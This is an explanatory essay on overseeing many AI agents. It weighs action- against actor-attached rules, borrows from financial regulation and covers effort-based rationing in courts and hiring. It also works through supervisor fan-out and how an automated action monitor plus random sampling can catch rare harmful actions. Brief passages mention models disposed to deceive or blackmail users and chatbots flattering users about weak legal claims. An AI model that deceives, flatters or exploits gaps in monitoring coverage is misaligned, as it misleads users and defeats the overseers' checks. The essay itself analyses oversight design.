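# Overseeing large numbers of AI agents: should rules attach to the action or to the actor?

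## What it means for a rule to attach to an action or to an actor

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with little step-by-step direction. If a tenant asks about a broken boiler, an ordinary chatbot gives advice, while an agent built on the same model can look up the landlord's address, write and send a complaint, and write again a week later if nobody replies. Agents cost little to run and can run without breaks, and anyone who can run one copy can usually run many. The people who must check what agents do, and the offices that receive what agents send, have limited time. Lawmakers and engineers can write rules about the act or about the party that performs it, and much of the disagreement over how to oversee agents is about which to choose.

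The blog post *Hannah Fry tries an AI agent* describes a May 2026 video, made for a wide audience, in which the Cambridge mathematician tries out an agent. Fry asked what happens to institutions when everyone commands thousands of agents. Her examples included complaints, queues, auction bids and applications for research grants.

At least one organisation already runs agents in such numbers. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures on the pace of its own AI development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* put the number at over 30,000. The count is Anthropic's own, and a company that builds agents is a poor guide to how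 many a typical firm or household runs.

### The parties, and three ways to oversee

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions and working memory. Two instances of the same model have the same abilities but may not have access to each other's work. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts and directs. For example, one instance might split a research question into six parts and give each part to a new instance.

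Several people and companies can have a role in what an agent does. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, which in the boiler case is the tenant. The developer is the company that makes the model, or, in the wording of *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), "the entity undertaking the process of creating an AI model". The deployer puts an agent built on that model to use, and in the boiler case might be an advice service that offers tenants a complaint-writing agent. One company can hold all these roles. Anthropic is developer, deployer and principal on its internal platform, so it is unusually easy to decide who is responsible there.

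Human oversight means people's ability to understand what an agent does, to intervene, and to stop it. In the most demanding form, a person must approve each action before the agent takes it, such as sending an email or deleting a file. A person can instead watch the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Or people can set a policy in advance for which tools an agent may use and how much it may spend, and have software apply it.

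These forms require very different amounts of human time, and users spend less of it when they can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked people who use Claude Code, its programming agent, and found that more experienced users more often let it run without manual approval. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) also grew, from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January.

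Agents on Anthropic's own platform take too many actions for a person to approve each one. According to Mint, an automated monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000. A second system reviews the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. People at Anthropic therefore oversee these agents mostly through policy and through the 50 or so transcripts that software selects for them each week. How much human oversight this provides depends on whether the software selects the right transcripts, which cannot be determined from the counts alone.

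### Speed limits, licences and number plates

An action-attached rule permits, limits or forbids an act regardless of who performs it. A speed limit, for example, applies to every driver. An actor-attached rule gives duties or permissions to an identified party. With a driving licence, the state tests a person once, grants a permission that covers thousands of later journeys, and can withdraw it. A police officer can establish that a car was speeding without knowing anything about the driver, but has to identify the driver to establish whether they may drive at all.

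The number plate links the act to an actor, but it doesn't set a limit or grant permission to drive. A roadside camera records a speed and a plate, the authority looks up the registered keeper, and in Britain the keeper must say who was driving. Without plates, the speed limit would still be law, but the camera could do little more than count offences.

Another way to enforce a speed limit is to build it into the vehicle. A speed limiter holds a lorry to its maximum without anybody learning the driver's name. Both methods are possible with AI agents. A bank's software can refuse any agent's payment above a set sum, even when the agent's origin is unknown. But a fine, a ban or a claim for damages needs a recipient, so a rule that works through punishment needs some equivalent of a number plate. That equivalent is thin identity, which links an agent's action to the human or organisation behind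 it. It differs from thick identity, which marks the boundary of one lasting agent with coherent goals.

A rule that applies to each act separately does not prevent harm caused by the number of acts. A housing office that requires every complaint to be truthful and in the right form can still be overwhelmed by forty thousand complaints that meet both requirements. The office could cap the total it accepts each day, which is still a rule about the act, but then a tenant who writes once would compete for a place with an agent that files complaints all night. A cap per person would be fairer, but it attaches to the actor, because somebody has to establish whose complaints these are, and anyone who can pass for a hundred people gets a hundred times the allowance.

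Licences have a different weakness, which is that they can end up covering an agent that nobody has tested. A person who passes a driving exam will probably drive much the same way a year later, but a developer can update a model overnight, and a user can give it new instructions in a minute.

### Which actor?

A car has one driver at a time, but with an agent, "the actor" may mean the agent itself, its user, its deployer or its developer. If a tenant's agent sends the housing office four hundred complaints about one boiler, for example, the actor may be the tenant or any of the other three.

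A rule on the agent could require registration, and let a registrar suspend an agent that misbehaves. The tenant can start a new instance in seconds, though, and whether the suspension has any effect then depends on what counts as the same agent. A rule on the user could limit complaints per household and make the tenant answer for the excess. Most people would find that easy to understand, but it falls on someone who may have had no idea that the agent would write four hundred times. (Fry's video also raised the question of whether the law should see an agent as a child, a piece of equipment or a dog, and the answer affects how much of the blame reaches the person in charge.)

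If the rule falls on the deployer, the advice service would have to set sending limits and keep records of what each agent did. These duties are convenient to place on the service because it chose the agent's tools and can change them for every customer at once. A tenant with some technical skill can get round the rule by running a freely downloadable model at home, which makes the tenant both user and deployer. A rule on the developer would reach further, since tests before release affect every agent that anyone builds on the model. But the developer doesn't see what happens at the housing office, where the four hundredth letter about a boiler is objectionable because of the 399 before it, not because of anything in the model.

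"Regulate the actor" is therefore at least four proposals. They need different information to enforce, and they leave different people with the bill.

### Activities and entities in financial regulation

Financial regulators have argued for years over a similar choice, between activity-based and entity-based regulation. In *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, thought imprecision had hurt the debate and defined both terms. By their definitions, an activity-based rule constrains firms in a single activity, and the regulator calibrates it by considering only that activity. Operational standards for payment services are an example, as long as they ignore whatever else the provider does. An entity-based rule constrains a combination of activities within a firm. Minimum capital requirements for banks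 are an example, because they tie part of a bank's funding, its capital, to the riskiness of its lending.

Borio and colleagues sort rules by what the regulator measures, which is close to the distinction between speed limit and licence but not the same. A driving licence attaches to an actor because it names a person, but by their test it would count as activity-based because the examiner assesses only driving. The difference matters for agents because a permit that lets a named agent make payments, regardless of its other powers, would attach to the actor but, like an activity rule, cover only the payments.

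Supporters of activity-based regulation appeal to fairness. Restoy (2021), in slides for a working group on financial technology, called "same activity, same regulation" a successful slogan and quoted the Institute of International Finance, an industry body, which wanted equal treatment "regardless of the entity undertaking that activity". The practical argument is that if a limit on mortgage lending applies only to banks, as some do, other lenders can take over the business. Borio and colleagues note that this creates room for regulatory arbitrage, the practice of moving an activity to wherever the rules are lightest. A limit that applies to all mortgage lenders closes that gap.

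Three American law professors, Jeremy Kress, Patricia McCoy and Daniel Schwarcz, drew on the 2008 financial crisis to argue for entity-based regulation in *Why Dismantling Nonbank SIFI Regulation Is a Serious Mistake* (2018), published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. (A SIFI is a systemically important financial institution, one whose failure could endanger the whole financial system.) Their main example is the insurer AIG, which sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults, and also lent out securities. When the swaps lost value, the firms borrowing its securities became alarmed and ended those transactions, and a fatal run on AIG followed. A regulator who examined each business separately would have missed how trouble in one brought down the other. The professors add that activity rules cover only activities somebody has already defined, and that firms can often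 escape them by slightly altering what they do.

American policy has gone back and forth. After the crisis Congress allowed for both approaches, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of federal regulators, placed four large companies (GE Capital, AIG, MetLife and Prudential) under special supervision. By October 2018 none of them remained under it. The council's 2019 guidance favoured regulating activities, a 2023 revision reversed that preference, and in March 2026 the council proposed restoring it. ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC proposes new guidelines for determining nonbank risks to financial stability* (2026) reported that, under the proposal, the council would designate a single firm only where an activities-based approach cannot or does not deal with the risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the council would look first at activities across markets "rather than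 single out individual firms". According to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of a meeting on 15 July, the council was still working on a final version.

Borio and colleagues prefer activity-based rules where the failure of an activity is itself the danger and a regulator can constrain that activity in isolation. They prefer entity-based rules where the danger comes from a firm that combines activities and then fails, and they see good reason to use both kinds together. The choice also depends on the rule's purpose. According to an argument Skinner (2021) published on his banking blog, activity-based rules may well be adequate for protecting consumers and combating money laundering, but financial stability requires entity-based rules.

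The test applies fairly well to AI agents. If the concern is payments above a certain sum, a rule on payments is enough. An agent that can read private mail, open any web page and send messages is a harder case. Each power may be harmless alone, but together they let an attacker use a web page to get the mail out. Somebody has to check the combination, which means looking at the particular agent or at whoever set it up.

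### Entity-based regulation for AI companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) applied the idea of attaching rules to the actor to companies that develop the most capable AI systems. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, they argued that the law should cover large developers as organisations rather than particular models or uses.

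Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection to rules that attach to models starts from SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and, after an amendment, cost over $100 million in computing. That month OpenAI released a preview of o1, which improves its answers by spending longer on each question, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A per-model threshold also doesn't account for the number of models working together, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel are any less dangerous than one large model merely because each took less computing to train.

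In their paper, rules on use come closest to rules that attach to the action. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments wherever an AI system made decisions that materially affected someone's access to jobs, loans, insurance and the like. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that, on their reading, a small business might have had to write an assessment for advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Their second point is stronger. Some dangers, such as a disposition to deceive, arise while the developer is training the model, and users have little ability to detect them. It makes little sense to put the duty on a user whom the system might blackmail.

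HB 1709 is a weak test of action-attached rules in general, however, because its problems came from a vague definition of the act and heavy paperwork requirements. Other action-attached rules, such as speed limits and payment ceilings, have neither problem.

In place of both approaches, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a trigger based on spending. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They call the figure illustrative and leave open what the rules should require, which could range from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo. They chose to regulate the company because they think a widely used AI system is more like a bank than a medicine. Regulators can approve medicines product by product because a medicine that has left the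 factory does not normally become riskier through something the manufacturer does later, whereas a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

One objection they consider is that a developer might split itself into several companies, each spending less than the threshold. They answer that courts and banking regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that with only five to ten firms at the frontier in the United States, any such trick would be obvious. This answer is persuasive for ten companies, but it would be much less persuasive for a rule that counted users or agents, because they number in the millions and a new one costs almost nothing to create.

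The other objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, whose makers spend far less than a billion dollars. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for those models, but maintain that the leading developers would still need their own rules. The trigger they propose also leaves out the advice service and the tenant, however many agents either runs. They note that the law already forbids many harmful uses, including fraud, and allow that new laws may be needed.

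## Why institutions depend on human effort being scarce

Fraud is illegal whether one agent commits it or a thousand do. Writing to a housing office about a broken boiler is legal, and the office wants tenants to do it, but it has only enough staff to handle the letters that tenants find time to write themselves. Many other institutions, such as journals, courts, grant committees and employers, can invite almost anyone to apply because most people never send an application.

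Fry's question about what happens when everyone commands thousands of agents rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Institutions ration access partly by effort. An application may cost nothing in money, but it takes an evening.
2. The effort carries information about the applicant's need, merit or sincerity.
3. AI removes most of the effort.
4. The institution still relies on people to judge what arrives.

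Two failures could follow. One is overload, where staff receive more than they can read, and the other is a loss of information, where they read everything but can no longer tell strong applications from weak ones. A court that receives twice as many honest, well-drafted claims is overloaded, but it knows as much about each claim as before. A scholarship committee that receives its usual 200 essays, all now fluent and to the point, has lost information but is no busier. Extra staff would help the court but do little for the committee.

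### Costly signals

A costly signal conveys information because it takes effort or ability to produce. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence modeled when such signals work. An employer in his model can observe an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. Education distinguishes applicants only if the more productive ones can acquire it with less money, time and strain overall. Otherwise everyone would acquire the same amount.

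In Spence's example, members of Group I are worth 1 to the employer and members of Group II are worth 2. Getting y units of education costs y for a member of Group I and y/2 for a member of Group II. The employer believes that anyone with at least y* of education belongs to Group II, so it offers them 2 and everyone else 1. A member of Group I who studies up to y* ends up with 2 − y*, compared with 1 for not studying, so Group I doesn't study if y* is above 1. A member of Group II ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. Any y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. The employer's belief turns out to be correct, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

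Suppose an AI tool cuts the cost of education in this example to a tenth for both groups. The employer can separate the groups again by requiring ten times as much education, since any y* between 10 and 20 now works. But if the tool makes the cost equal for both groups, no standard works, because any standard worth meeting for Group II is also worth meeting for Group I. So a signal can still work after its cost falls, at least where the institution has room to raise its standard, as long as strong applicants keep their advantage.

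Losing a signal can also benefit the applicants. Without signalling, Spence's employer would pay everyone the average, 2 − q, where q is the share of applicants in Group I. That is more than the 1 that Group I gets with signalling. If no more than half the applicants belong to Group I, Group II is better off too, because the average is then at least 1.5, and its members were keeping less than 1.5 after the cost of their education. In the same way, some of the effort that people put into applications leaves all of them worse off than if nobody made it.

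### Ordeals

A housing office needs to know how badly a tenant needs the boiler mended, not how able the tenant is, and the effort a tenant puts into asking can help it judge that. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982), Nichols and Zeckhauser examined what economists now call ordeals, which are burdens other than payment that a person must bear to qualify for a benefit. Eyal and Herlitz, who write about the ethics of ordeals, give long waits, travel and form-filling in healthcare as examples.

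They also quote an illustration from Nichols and Zeckhauser in which one person would gain 100 units of well-being from a benefit and another would gain 10. An ordeal that takes 11 units from each of them deters the second person but not the first. Unlike Spence's education, the ordeal is an equal burden on both people, and it sorts them because they stand to gain different amounts, so office staff don't have to judge the applicants. If the ordeal is a form and an agent can reduce the burden of filling it in to 1 unit, both people apply and the staff have to do the sorting themselves.

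Effort never sorted applicants as neatly as the illustration suggests. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* (Hanna, Alatas and colleagues, 2012), a paper on cash aid in Indonesia, points out that a rich person loses more income from an hour spent applying, but the hour may reduce a poor person's well-being more. In theory, making people work harder for aid could therefore direct it towards the poor or away from them. For example, a tenant with two jobs and a sick child may need the boiler more than anyone else in the building but be the first to give up on the form.

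### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

The most detailed evidence of lost information comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post one-off jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. In April 2023 the company gave members on its more expensive plans a button that generates a proposal from the job description and the worker's profile. Employers can't see who has used it.

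In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications for them. To measure how well each worker had tailored a proposal, they used a language model to score it 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine questions. Five questions were about the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the post and understood how complex the task was. The other four were about general qualities such as clear English. Galdin and Silbert gave the five job-specific scores double weight, and set them to zero if the worker had pasted almost the same text into another application. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

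Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employers were willing to pay more for proposals tailored to their job posts. Scoring one standard deviation higher for tailoring raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the bid by about $26, in a market where the average bid was about $150. Workers took an average of only a minute and a half from opening a post to applying, but those who took longer wrote better-tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

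Both links weakened or broke once AI could do the writing. Among proposals written with the button, the ones that took longer scored lower, and across the site a well-tailored proposal no longer predicted a well-finished job. For jobs posted after late March 2024, one standard deviation of tailoring was worth about $15 to an employer. That was about two-fifths less than before, though the paper's abstract gives the impression that employers had stopped paying for tailoring. Proposals' scores varied more than before, and employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they learned less about the worker from the difference.

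Galdin and Silbert then estimated who would lose if proposals became entirely useless. They modeled the market using data from before ChatGPT, then removed the proposals, so that employers had only prices and visible facts such as a worker's reputation. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers lose partly because they tend to have higher costs and so can't compete as well on price. The combined gains of workers and employers fell by only 1%, so the main effect was to shift jobs from more able workers to less able ones. These figures are for a market where proposals carry no information, and the real market had not gone that far by 2024.

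In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the launch of the same button, using more than 5 million letters from eight months of 2023. They measured tailoring more simply, by how closely the important words in a letter matched those in the job post. Only certain membership plans included the button, so they could compare workers who gained access with workers who didn't. Using it raised a letter's tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. Workers whose letters had been poorly tailored gained the most, which would be a concern under Spence's model.

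After the button launched, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations that an employer starts with an applicant) fell by 52%. The button produced only 16.8% of the letters, but the correlation also fell for letters written without the button, so workers who still tailored their own letters got less credit for it. This part of the study compares the whole market before and after the launch, without a control group, and GPT-4 had come out only a month earlier, so the button may not account for all of the fall.

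When employers knew less, they relied more on reputation. The correlation between callbacks and the site's reputation score, which reflects a worker's record there, rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, wages or completed jobs, which suggests that an institution can lose one source of information and keep working by using another. But newcomers have no record, and reputation is a poor substitute even for workers who have one. In Galdin and Silbert's model, reputation and the other visible facts about workers accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability.

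Both studies cover only small jobs on one website, but other hiring studies have found similar results. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not win them more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters cared little about. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good human-written letters. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) examined entrepreneurs' pitches as well as job applications. According to Cui and colleagues, its experiment showed that generative AI can make screening less accurate.

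Employers on Freelancer.com also had far more applications to read. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin described employers receiving around 60 within a few minutes. In the data that she and Silbert used, the average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, but they estimate that the number an employer considered rose only from about 12 to about 17.

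### Lawsuits without lawyers

An employer can leave forty applications unread, and a magazine can stop taking submissions. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* did so temporarily in February 2023, after submissions reached five times their usual number. Its editor, Neil Clarke, blamed language models for the increase and said, "We can't hear the people we're trying to listen to." *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) begins with this episode because the United States federal courts, which it studies, can't refuse new filings in the same way.

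Anyone may bring a federal civil case without a lawyer. Shah and Levy examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from 2005 onwards, excluding prisoners' petitions. The share in which at least one side had no lawyer stayed at around 11% for almost two decades, then reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of cases in which at least one side had no lawyer rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number in which both sides had lawyers barely changed. Nearly all the growth came from people bringing cases rather than defending them. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened. There was almost no growth in patent and securities cases, which need long and specialised work.

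These cases also generate more paperwork. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which are the motions, replies, orders, hearing dates and other items in a court's record of a case. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI tools became common. Averaged over the whole period since late 2022, the increase was 64%. Part of the increase comes from a larger number of cases, but entries per case also rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. In cases with lawyers on both sides, entries per case rose by 23%, so lawyers appear to be filing more as well.

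These findings don't prove that AI caused the increase. Chatbots became available to everyone at once, so there are no unaffected courts to compare with, and Shah and Levy call their results descriptive. But AI is the likeliest explanation, given the long stability beforehand, the pattern across types of case, and the results of a commercial AI-text detector they ran on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year. The detector flagged one of the 800 complaints filed from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026.

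It is harder to say whether the courts are overloaded. They were closing about the same share of self-represented cases within 180 days as before the pandemic. Judges and clerks are therefore getting through more documents in the same time, but the records don't show whether they read each one less carefully. Courts have few ways to lighten this load because Congress sets the number of judges and current guidance bars federal judges from using AI to draft opinions, so the fourth premise holds more firmly here than almost anywhere else. Shah and Levy are also concerned about government agencies, which must do as much work as before to answer each lawsuit, while the people suing them can now file with less.

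### The people whom effort kept out

Shah and Levy found little sign that cases got worse after AI tools made drafting easier. The cases should have got worse if the work of drafting had been screening out weak claims. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI tools spread and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23% of the total, and outright losses fell from 19% to 13%.

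The absolute numbers matter more to the people involved. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. A settlement doesn't prove that a claim was good, since a defendant may pay just to end the case, and outright wins remained below 1%. Still, many of the people who obtained the additional settlements might once have given up before filing.

Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* reports less encouraging results. It covers about 2.8 million federal filings and finds much the same growth, with the share of plaintiffs suing without a lawyer rising from 11.33% to 16.94%. It also examines 12,842 complaints, mainly in civil rights, and flags those with features typical of AI writing, such as sentences of similar length and a high density of words common in chatbot output. Among complaints written freely, not on a court's standard form, the flagged ones cited more law, with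 a median of 6.0 citations per thousand words against 4.4. Courts nevertheless dismissed 61.1% of these flagged complaints, compared with 53.6% of the unflagged ones, and the plaintiffs who filed them were no more likely to win.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Flagged complaints made up about one in six of the closed cases that Cohen-Sasson compared, so a dismissal rate 7.5 percentage points higher for them would raise the overall rate by little more than one point, too little to stand out in Shah and Levy's averages. The flag is imprecise, because some unflagged complaints will have had AI help and some flagged ones none. Many recent cases are also still open.

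Cohen-Sasson offers several explanations that the data can't distinguish between. Federal judges ask whether the facts in a complaint make a plausible case, and a chatbot may be better at supplying citations than at drawing out what happened to the person. Easier drafting may also bring in weaker cases. And chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a person with a poor claim may come away believing it is a good one. On any of these explanations, people have gained access to drafting, which is less than access to justice. Still, if more people sue and the success rate stays the same, more people win. Access to drafting also has some value to those who lose, because a court has at least received their complaint.

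The second premise therefore seems much stronger for job proposals than for lawsuits. A worker who spends an extra minute reading a job post is already doing a little of what the employer wants to pay for. Drafting a federal complaint takes legal skill, which has very little to do with whether an employer discriminated against someone. An institution that relies on this kind of effort keeps its caseload manageable by turning away people with good claims as well as people with bad ones.

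AI may be bringing new people to court, but not necessarily those who most need help. Of the complaints flagged for AI use, 79.4% came from people who hadn't appeared in the sample before, compared with 70.2% of unflagged complaints, so the growth isn't just habitual litigants suing more often. However, the share of self-represented plaintiffs whose fee the court waived because they couldn't pay fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Uptake also varied by region, from about 15% of complaints flagged in the Ninth Circuit to 33% in the Tenth.

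Agents could make this inequality worse, because the number a person can run matters as well as whether they have one. A landlord with two hundred flats can pay for agents that answer every complaint within the hour and appeal every decision, while the tenant has one agent or none. People without the tools can also lose ground without doing anything differently. On Freelancer.com, tailoring a letter by hand counted for less once other workers could do it with a button. But the button helped weak writers more than strong ones, so a cheap and widely available agent might narrow the gap between a tenant and a landlord's solicitor.

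### From chatbots to agents

Almost all of this evidence concerns people using AI to write, not agents acting with little direction. A freelancer still had to choose a job, generate the text and send it. A person suing without a lawyer still had to decide to sue, file the papers and respond when the other side objected. An agent could do most of that. It could search a year of a tenant's bank statements for disputable charges and write to each company repeatedly. If easier drafting alone nearly doubled the number of self-represented cases, agents that also find grievances and pursue them could plausibly add many more.

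Some applicants on Freelancer.com were probably already automated. For about a quarter of the applications in their data, Galdin and Silbert found either no record of the worker opening the job post or a time between opening it and applying that was negative or too short to be real. They think these workers were probably reading posts through a software interface instead of the website.

After AI arrived, the time a worker spent on an application still predicted whether they would do the job well, though employers could no longer infer that time from the text. Cui and colleagues found that most workers submitted the AI-generated draft with little or no change. When a given worker spent one standard deviation longer editing, their chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, which is about two-thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. If agents also take over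 the editing, this difference between careful and careless workers may disappear.

Neither institution depended on effort alone, which weakens the first premise a little. Freelancer.com capped bids at six a month for free members and up to a hundred for members whose plan included the button. Federal courts charged $405 to file unless a judge waived the fee, but self-represented cases still nearly doubled. For many of those plaintiffs, the writing must have been a bigger obstacle than the fee.

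### Cheaper agreements

Agents make it easier to send messages to institutions, but they might also settle matters that would otherwise end up there. Economists use the term transaction costs for the time and money people spend finding someone to deal with, agreeing terms and making sure the other side keeps to them. When these costs exceed the gain, a deal that would otherwise benefit everyone doesn't happen. Suppose a £400 repair to a shared boiler would save each of forty tenants £20 a year. The repair is worth doing at £10 each, but nobody wants to spend three evenings knocking on doors and chasing promises. Forty agents could work out the split in minutes, and the housing office would receive at most one letter.

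Making messages easy to send doesn't remove every obstacle to a deal like this. A tenant can tell their agent to claim that the repair is worth nothing to them, in the hope that the other thirty-nine will pay. The agents also have to know whether another agent's promise binds the tenant it represents. Otherwise, half of the money may never arrive.

The results from Freelancer.com give some reason for caution. The button made it easier to approach an employer, and applications became better tailored, yet Cui and colleagues saw no rise in the number of workers hired. They cite a study by Wiles and Horton of a similar market, where AI helped employers write job posts. Employers posted more jobs, but the number of matches didn't increase. Apparently, the effort of writing wasn't what had been preventing deals in either market. Agents that could also check a stranger's references, or hold back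 payment until the work is finished, would reduce other obstacles to making an agreement, which may have been larger.

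## How many agents a person can oversee

Other people's software creates extra work for courts and employers, but people who run agents also create work for themselves, because somebody has to check what the agents do. Since the early 2000s, robotics researchers have studied the similar question of how many machines one person can supervise.

### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Their formula compares how long a robot can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable (its neglect tolerance) with how long the person needs to deal with it each time (the interaction effort):

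fan-out = (neglect tolerance + interaction effort) / interaction effort

Fan-out, the number of agents one person can oversee, is the time an agent can run unattended divided by the time each intervention takes, plus one. If an agent can run for 20 minutes before it needs a person, and each intervention takes 2 minutes, the fan-out is 20/2 + 1, or 11. A person who gives two minutes to each of eleven agents in turn gets back to the first after 22 minutes, just as its 20 unattended minutes run out. At that ratio, the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform would need about 2,700 people watching them at any one time.

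Doubling the unattended time to 40 minutes raises the fan-out to 21, and so does halving the intervention to one minute. But improving one can make the other worse. For example, Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that can work alone for longer only if its user writes the instructions in formal logic. They also expected each intervention to take longer as the number of robots grew, because the person has to find the robot that needs help and work out what it was doing. They thought the effort of regaining context was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. The same applies to AI agents. Before approving the deletion of a folder, a person has to read enough of the agent's record to know what the folder is for, and if the agent has worked all night, that can take a morning.

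Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* related the number of robots to activity time and interaction time, which gives the same answer if activity time runs from the start of one intervention to the start of the next. In *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), people who directed simulated robots in a search task gained little from having more than about eight, although the number depends heavily on the task. Researchers still use the fan-out formula. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone supervision, estimated that each drone needed its pilot about once every 263 seconds and that taking manual control took about 38 seconds, including 5 to grasp the situation. It used the resulting fan-out to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones.

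### When several agents need attention at once

A fan-out of 11 assumes that the agents need help one after another, at even intervals. In a standard queueing model, the times still average 20 minutes and 2 minutes but vary at random (they are exponentially distributed). Some requests then arrive while the person is busy with another agent and have to wait.

| Agents | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait before the person responds | Average number of agents running |
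|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 2.2 minutes | 6.6 |
| 11 | 84% | 4.3 minutes | 8.4 |
| 20 | over 99% | 18 minutes | 10 |

The person can complete at most one intervention every two minutes, and each intervention keeps an agent running for 20 minutes on average. So no more than ten agents can be running on average, however many the person starts. Going from 11 agents to 20 adds fewer than two running agents and quadruples the wait for each request.

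An operator with a low average workload may still be unable to answer every alert promptly. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) timed the help that a single robot needed with four tasks and estimated that ten such robots would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time. The paper warns that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

How much a delay matters depends on what the agent does in the meantime. An agent that has stopped to ask permission only loses time, but one that has misunderstood its instructions may carry on, and the person may not know that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones), added both sorts of delay to the fan-out formula, making fan-out one plus the unattended time divided by the sum of the interaction time and the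 waiting time. If an agent's problems go unnoticed for an average of four minutes, the earlier example becomes 1 + 20/(2 + 4), or about 4 agents instead of 11.

They tested this with 12 people, each supervising four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. Participants took an average of 82 seconds to deal with a drone after turning to it. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds while the participant finished with another, but 264 seconds when the participant hadn't realised they needed help. In the busier of two scenarios, including these delays lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the computer helped. The drop was 36% in the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired their weapons unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but in both scenarios unnoticed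 problems accounted for well over half of the waiting.

Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which people performed significantly worse when busy more than 70% of the time. In the queueing example, a 70% limit would allow eight agents. An organisation that assigns each person eleven agents because the formula allows it therefore leaves no room for bad timing or a lapse of attention.

### Finding one harmful action among thousands

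A supervisor who can't check every action can check a random sample. If a fraction p of actions is harmful, the chance that n random checks include at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, 300 checks have about a 3% chance of finding one. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 checks. At two minutes each, 300 checks take 10 hours, while 30,000 take 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work for one person.

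These numbers hold only if the reviewer recognises every harmful action on sight. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, a 95% chance requires about 60,000 checks.

Finding one harmful action is also much easier than finding them all. Suppose the agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. The 30,000 checks would find about three on average and miss the rest. That may be good enough when the harmful actions have a common cause, such as a badly worded instruction, because the supervisor can correct the instruction for every agent. It helps little if each harmful action has a different cause, or if the agent has already sent the money.

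Sampling works much better for measuring how common a problem is, provided the problem is fairly common. If 300 random checks find nothing, the supervisor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of actions are harmful. But that result is almost no evidence about harm that occurs once in 10,000 actions, which is a hundred times rarer.

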